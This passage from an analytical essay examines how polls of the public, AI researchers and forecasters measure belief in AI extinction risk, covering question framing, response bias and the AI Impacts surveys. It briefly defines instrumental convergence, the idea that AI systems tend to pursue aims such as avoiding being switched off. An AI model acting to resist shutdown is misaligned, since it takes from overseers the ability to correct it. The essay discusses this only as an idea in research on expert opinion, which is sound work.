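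The two surveys also contradict each other. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 15% for AI alone but 5% for all causes together, which can't be less likely than AI alone. The samples and questions differed, but this contradiction suggests that many people have no probability in mind until a pollster asks for one. Some write 50% to mean that they have no idea, a habit psychologists call the fifty-fifty blip. Replacing numbers with words wouldn't solve this. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found the blip more pronounced when probabilities were expressed in words than in numbers.

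### Careless and agreeable respondents

Some respondents don't read the question. Suppose 8% of them answer at random on a five-point scale. Two-fifths of these people will land in the top two categories, which adds 3.2 percentage points. If 10% of the attentive respondents belong in those categories, the pollster will report

0.92 × 10% + 0.08 × 40% = 9.2% + 3.2% = 12.4%

About a quarter of the people in the top two categories would then be there by accident. The same carelessness would turn a true 50% into 49.2%, so random answers raise the measured share for rare beliefs and slightly lower it for common ones. They can't explain why 73% of Americans say they are concerned, but they could account for a good part of a figure like 9%. Rethink Priorities screened for this with attention checks, which catch only some careless respondents. In each of its two American surveys, it excluded between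 3% and 4% of recruits because they failed a check, left questions unanswered or did not consent.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, is a bigger worry for questions about the one-sentence warning of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Asking whether people supported or opposed the statement gave almost the same result, 58% to 22%. The think tank randomized the order of the answers so that neither side gained from coming first, but everyone still read a statement in favour of the idea.

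A pollster could measure acquiescence by showing the statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. If 59% agreed with the statement and 51% agreed with its opposite, the shares would total 110%, so at least 10% of people would have agreed with whichever one they were shown.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

The 26% who disagreed don't all deny the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed and explained why. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought humans would stay in control (8.8%), pointed to AI's benefits (8.8%), thought AI incapable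 of such harm, often because it had no feelings (5%), or brought up science fiction (2.9%).

People who flatly rejected the idea of extinction made up about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of 31.2%). This is a minimum, because others may have thought the same but given a different reason. Many who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Those who said "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023, and one complained that Siri couldn't take down a text message. Someone who gave that reason then might not give it after the attack on Hugging Face.

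These explanations also help reconcile two findings about age. Adults under 30 were the most worried in YouGov's 2023 poll, but Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the statement among 18- to 24-year-olds. In the follow-up, 43% of the younger people who disagreed said other priorities were more important, compared with 28% of the older ones, so some young people may have feared AI but still put a problem such as climate change first.

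Agreement with the same statement varies widely between samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. That is 11 points above the estimate from a month earlier, too much for sampling error to explain. The earlier poll covered all adults and drew on a different panel. In 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Their youth may explain part of the difference, but most 18- to 24-year-olds in the national survey agreed, so Harvard students, or those who answered, must have differed in some other way.

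### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the AI risk community often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second used equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

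The headlines about extinction had a modest effect on beliefs about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 rise could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if the headlines did nothing.

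One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, with an uncorrected *p* of 0.45. That change and its *p*-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42 among Americans. The third experiment included no Britons, so it could not have detected an effect confined to them.

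Participants in that experiment rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact. This is odd, since they were asked how significant each outcome would be "if it were to occur", and no impact is larger than extinction. Many people probably gave existential outcomes lower impact ratings because they doubted they would happen. If so, even careful questions don't fully separate how bad people think an outcome would be from how likely they think it is.

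The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These resources are limited, so devoting them to one kind of risk can leave less for the other even when people worry about both.

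The argument about institutions needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of it into two premises: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype and investment distract from present harms. The first premise is uncertain because the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, without either causing the other. The second is uncertain because heavy investment doesn't obviously stop a regulator from addressing bias in AI systems. To settle the matter, researchers would have to trace where grants, staff and legislative time went as existential risk became a higher priority, and what they would otherwise have gone to.

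### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to an audience at Harvard for about an hour. He presented the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience answered the same question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

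About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people were choosing between seven bands and it moved up by one. Estimates rose most, by 12 points on average, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but two people are far too few to show that expertise makes anyone resistant to the argument.

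The audience was unusual, because 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who give up an evening for a talk about that book are likely to be worried or curious already, so the study can't show how the talk would affect people who wouldn't have chosen to attend. Self-selection alone wouldn't make answers rise during the evening, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after the talk. But there was no control group, so the rise could also come from answering the same question twice, the mood of the room, or a sense of what the speaker hoped to hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, which is another reason for caution.

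A stronger study would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or an unrelated lecture, and question them again months later. The Harvard result does not show whether the newcomers' change of mind lasted or faded within days.

Even people who accept the argument that AI poses an existential risk may not act on it. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

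Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation. They think the extinction risk is real, so they had no reason to belittle it, though they were arguing for campaigns to talk about jobs and children instead. Their method ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last of six could still persuade people more than no message would. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could affect its result considerably. One odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the mental health theme's overall result, and three different messages on extinction might have done better.

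### Which format suits which question

A rating scale measures attitudes well enough if the pollster keeps the wording fixed and pays more attention to changes than to levels. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Opinion is very unlikely to have shifted that far so quickly. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had offered fewer answer options.

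A question about belief should ask for a number. Given the results from the "1 in X" format, a careful pollster would have half the sample answer in percentages and the other half in odds, and would publish the full spread of answers. If the two halves still differed by a factor of thousands, the pollster should conclude that the public has no settled probability to report.

People reveal their priorities only when they have to choose. An open question is better for finding out what is on their minds, while a list is better for comparing threats that some of them would have forgotten. Specialists' answers also depend on the format. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts picked three top concerns, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity.

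Surveys can easily overstate support for a policy if the question leaves out the policy's drawbacks. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gap on either of the other features.

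The 56% looks much milder than the 81% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that safety mattered more than leading in innovation, but it doesn't measure how many people care about safety, since someone who does may still pick the other proposal for the rest of its contents. Voters in elections also choose between packages of policies, so the conjoint result is probably the better guide to how much a preference for safety would help a candidate. The preference was weaker in India than in Britain, Germany or the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. But the proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people who put safety first may never have thought about extinction.

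## What surveys of AI researchers find

Most people who answer national polls know little about AI, so sceptics can attribute their fears to films and headlines, but it is harder to explain the fears of people who publish AI research that way. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed these researchers about the worst outcomes of AI four times since 2016, and its surveys are the source of the best-known figures on what AI researchers believe. Critics say that the questions invite alarm and that the wrong people answer them, and both complaints can be partly tested.

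### Four surveys in eight years

Katja Grace has led all four surveys. Her team selects people who recently published at leading conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation, then looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. From 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey in detail, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the results of the fourth.

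| Survey | Venues | Responses | Response rate | Chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | Asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes: median 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted | 10% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work because researchers in a pilot had replied much more often when paid. It also sent at least four reminders.

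Respondents were asked about the worst outcomes twice. They first had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. Later, each person received one of three direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

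| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report the same range in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

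The publicity of 2023 didn't make researchers more pessimistic. ChatGPT had spread around the world, and two open letters about the dangers of AI had made headlines. Respondents in 2023 also expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than respondents in 2022 had. But the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the averages on the direct questions hardly changed. If news coverage or other researchers had been the source of their fears, these numbers should have gone up.

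Researchers' risk estimates rose slightly in the fourth survey. The median on the undated question doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. Across all three direct questions, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Grace's team published these results in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation, but researchers had answered in December 2024, so nothing that happened in 2026 can have influenced their answers.

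A later poll is much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is so small that the 30% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and finding a major risk plausible is a much weaker claim than predicting extinction.

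### How a median of 5% goes with a mean of 16%

As with the public's answers, a few very high numbers pull the mean well above the median. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is 178/11, or about 16.2%. The last two people account for 125 of the 178 points, so the mean depends mostly on them. The median would still be 5% if they had both said 20%. Five of the eleven gave 10% or more. These invented answers closely resemble the real ones from 2023.

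"AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%" is therefore a poor summary. In the example, only two people said 5%, while five said at least 10% and four said less than 2.5%.

If one of the two people who said 5% says 10% instead, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises only to 16.6%. Something similar probably happened between 2023 and 2024. On the undated question, slightly fewer than half of the researchers must have given 10% or more in 2023, since the median was below 10%, and at least half did in 2024. People prefer round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. It would therefore be wrong to report that researchers' fears had doubled, even though the median did.

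The 5% could be a habitual answer, since it is a conventional number for a danger that someone thinks is small but doesn't want to dismiss. A stronger version of this worry is that people write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of her methods, replies that such a person would write 0% or 1%, and that the theory can't explain the many answers of 10%, 20% and 50%. It also notes that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, though more thought should have lowered inflated guesses.

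This is a convincing reply to the claim that the whole distribution is too high by a factor of thousands, but a less convincing one to the milder suspicion that 5% often means "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". Asking researchers for odds in the "1 in X" format, which drastically lowered the public's answers, would be a good test of that suspicion. AI Impacts knew of only one study that had found this effect, and its participants were not AI researchers.

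### What the questions do to the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects the main objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He called the questions about extinction baseless speculation because they didn't specify how it would happen.

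The results allow a rough test of both men's objections. Only one of the questions about the worst outcomes was conditional on high-level machine intelligence. In that question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. If the condition inflated the estimates, this question should have produced the highest average, but it produced the lowest, at 9%. This is probably because respondents could assign more to disaster only by assigning less to the better outcomes.

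This makes the direct questions look less reliable. Researchers gave an average probability nearly twice as high when asked about extinction alone as when they had to divide probability between the worst outcome and the others. Yet "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment, so consistent respondents should have given it the higher figure. Dietterich was wrong about the assumption, but he had reason to suspect that asking about extinction alone makes it seem more likely.

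Describing a mechanism in more detail, as van Erven wanted, might well have raised the researchers' estimates. One of the direct questions does name a mechanism, human failure to control advanced AI. Extinction by this route can't be more probable than extinction by AI in any way, yet the average estimate was 19.4% for the first and 16.2% for the second. With samples of 661 and 1,321, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. People often judge an event more likely once they hear a cause for it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

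Forecasts of when machines will outdo people are even less consistent. In 2024 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. It also mentions a suspicion that experts place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks. Grace's respondents have not done that, as their date for all tasks was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

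Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer, and the researchers have no track record that would make up for it. AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think their forecasts highly reliable. It defends the survey on the more modest ground that it disproves the claim, once common, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For that purpose, the researchers' guesses need to be sincere and reasonably representative, but they don't need to be accurate.

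### Who answers

It is hard to establish whether the respondents to the 2023 survey are representative, because 85% of the researchers contacted didn't reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract junior people, who have less email, and people keen to be heard.

Grace's team checked part of this by comparing public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right about seniority. Women were 66% as likely and people in industry 61%. These differences seem to have had little effect on the results, because most of the characteristics had little connection with people's views. Researchers in industry and universities, for example, gave the same median probability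 of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate researchers' concern.

Nobody can look up the opinions of people who didn't answer. AI Impacts relies on indirect evidence:

- In 2023, 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so respondents weren't leaving in disgust when they came to extinction.
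- About one in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough ceiling on the number of committed safety researchers.
- Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

Grace had also tried invitations with different logos in 2022, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's. She noticed no systematic difference in who replied, though she doesn't claim it was a careful experiment.

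The last item on the list is the best evidence, since a person who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to join a survey in order to sound the alarm about it. But it doesn't rule out a milder bias, and a mild bias would be enough to move the median. Let *s* be the share of respondents who hold some view and *p* the share among everyone invited. People who hold the view must then have been

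*r* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

times as likely to respond as people who don't. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share were only half, *r* would be about 1.4, and any greater bias would put the true median below 5%. The gap in response between industry and universities was at least that large, so a gap of the same size between worried and unworried researchers is easy to imagine.

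Selective response would have to be far stronger to account for the fear if it were really a fringe belief among researchers. On the same question, 38% gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 10% of all researchers held that view, they would need to have been about 5.5 times as likely to respond as the rest, and none of the team's checks suggests a difference close to that size. Selective response could have raised a true median of 2% or 3% to 5%, but it probably didn't create the large worried minority.

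People who, like Dietterich, open the survey but leave without answering anything could have only a limited effect on its results. They make up about 15% of those who open it, and extinction doesn't come up until the third page. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%. That would put the median just below 5%, but nearly half would still give a chance of 5% or more.

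Mitchell also objected that the team doesn't invite authors from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on the ethics of AI. The team hasn't tested whether this affects the results. When it went from two venues to six in 2023, opinions at the original two were very similar to those in the full sample, but none of the six specialises in ethics. Researchers at FAccT and AIES might give lower probabilities of extinction, or they might object to the question as van Erven did.

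### Who pays, and what another team found

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers told Scientific American that these links may have influenced how the team asked about existential risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction by AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In the AI Impacts reply, she adds that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias.

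These are decent answers to a charge of rigging the results, but they don't address the choice of subject. Every respondent who completed the 2023 survey had to consider something like extinction twice, while only about half rated how worrying misinformation, inequality and other familiar dangers were. A funder with different interests might have paid for a survey that did the opposite, so the best check is a survey by people outside this circle.

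Cian O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025. When asked an open question about their main concern, 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts points out that the survey had a 4% response rate and that its organisers seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, so it is at least as exposed to non-response bias as Grace's survey.

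The two surveys can both be right, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as their main concern, just as most Americans who think extinction is likely still put other issues first when they vote. Grace's respondents rank the dangers in much the same way. In 2024, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2023, a majority called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

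Researchers also disagree about whether to slow down. The fourth survey asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A third chose a faster pace, a third a slower one, and most of the rest the current one. The share wanting a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. A far larger share, 72%, wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

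### Whether the doubters know less

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about common ideas in AI safety and common objections to it. Their answers formed two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

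Field thinks some experts doubt the risk because they haven't met the arguments for it, in which case better explanations would change their minds. But causation could equally run the other way. People who are already worried read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, while people who think the worry is silly have no reason to. Similarly, few people who reject astrology know what a trine is, but learning the term wouldn't change their minds. The AI risk community also coined or popularised many of the terms in the survey, so testing whether people know them partly measures how much time they have spent around that community.

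The 2023 survey found a weak link between how much researchers had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and how worried they were. Those who had thought a lot about them gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that worry may lead people to think more about the subject.

One table in their preprint greatly overstates the link, almost certainly because two figures were swapped. It shows 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% can't be correct, because the next table gives the first group's median for that outcome as 5%. If the figures were swapped, 71% is the share who gave an extremely *good* outcome more than 10%, and the share for an extremely bad one is 41%. Averaging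 41% and 34%, weighted by group size, gives about 38%, which matches the share of all respondents at 10% or above. On these corrected figures, people who think more about the subject are slightly more worried and no less hopeful.

Separating the two readings would require teaching the safety arguments and the best objections to a random half of a group of researchers, then comparing their estimates with the other half's. Soares's talk at Harvard only loosely resembled this, since it had one advocate and no control group.

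### Researchers beside everyone else

In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities answered a questionnaire before the Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times what AI researchers had given in 2023 for the next 100 years.

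| Group | Date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
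| Harvard audience, before Soares's talk | March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | About 50% | 50.5% |

Safety leaders have studied the question longer than most researchers, so their higher numbers may reflect something the others missed. Their numbers may also be higher because people who think the danger is large are more likely to build a career on it. Someone who put it at 0.1% would probably have done something else. A survey taken after people have chosen their careers can't separate these explanations.

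The Harvard audience shows how much self-selection can affect survey results, even among people without specialist knowledge. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI researchers' survey, but their audience's average answer before the talk was three times as high as the researchers'. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to their changes to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

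Selection affects researchers too, though in their case it probably makes them more hopeful. People who expect AI to make the world worse are less likely to spend their careers improving AI. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology, like it, or earn their living from it. If selection is a reason to discount the safety leaders' pessimism, it is also a reason to discount the experts' optimism.

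The public looks more pessimistic in the table as well. The median American adult gave extinction three times the probability that researchers gave to the broader outcome of extinction or disempowerment, though this comparison is shaky because the public's numbers change so much with the format. Many researchers evidently think other people's worries about AI are more confused than their own. When Grace's team asked them in 2023 how far concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

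Some of the alarming figures from expert surveys cover disasters much smaller than extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a single very bad cyberattack could qualify on financial losses alone without threatening humanity's survival.

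An AAAI survey from early 2025 suggests one reason why many researchers give extinction a low probability. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A researcher who believes this can think extinction is unlikely and still expect that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if it were built. If current methods went further than expected, that researcher's estimate could rise quickly, even if their views on alignment stayed the same.

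The views of the people building the most advanced systems matter most to Coxon's claim, but these surveys cover that group worst. Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks frontier companies are probably under-represented in its sample, because they publish less and less at the conferences from which the sample is drawn. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tried to fill the gap with filmed interviews of current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

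Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews at that point, and only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders hold the belief Coxon described, but not how common it is. An anonymous survey of everyone on the companies' technical staff could measure that, provided that the pretraining engineers responded as readily as the safety teams.

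## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates find

The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey answered quickly, earned the same fee whatever they said, and never had to defend a number to someone who disagreed. In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, participants spend weeks or months on the questions, write out their reasons and read other people's, and can win money for doing well. Some are superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Those forecasts were mostly about politics and economics, and covered at most the next couple of years.

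Paying people for accuracy is hard when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and there are no good proxies for the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock do this work, therefore uses a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and they earn more the closer that prediction is. If careful people tend to arrive at the truth, looking for the truth is a good way to predict their answers, but participants can also do well by knowing how the group usually answers.

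### Four months of argument in 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. Participants forecast dozens of questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Over four stages, they exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The tournament offered prizes for persuasive reasoning.

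The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for all causes combined in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and those for extinction from AI in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

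| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Teams that argued for low numbers often said that killing everyone is very hard, since an AI would have to hunt down people on small islands and in remote villages who posed no threat to it, but the small gap between these percentages means that this can't be the main source of the disagreement.

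Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war. The median expert put the probability of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. For extinction by AI, the ratio was about eight. Across both groups, people who gave high probabilities for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Some of the gap probably comes from general differences in how dangerous people think the world is, or in how they handle small probabilities.

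The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from a small and unusual set of experts. It is still lower than the 5% estimate from Grace's much larger sample in 2023, which was for a broader outcome that included disempowerment.

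### Why so few people changed their minds

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not change each other's forecasts much, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the organisers' hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates.

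Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They say the result would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners, but less so if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when they were in less danger of being proved wrong. Two findings fit this account. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, when events might soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

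The first finding can be explained without groupthink. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it exceeds human abilities, and very dangerous afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extraordinary ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain without groupthink. People who spend their time with others who agree with them may not realise how unusual their opinions are.

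Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, often with anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wished there had been calls to discuss assumptions in depth. Peter McCluskey, a participant who believed AI was dangerous, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was hype, so he had no case ready for them.

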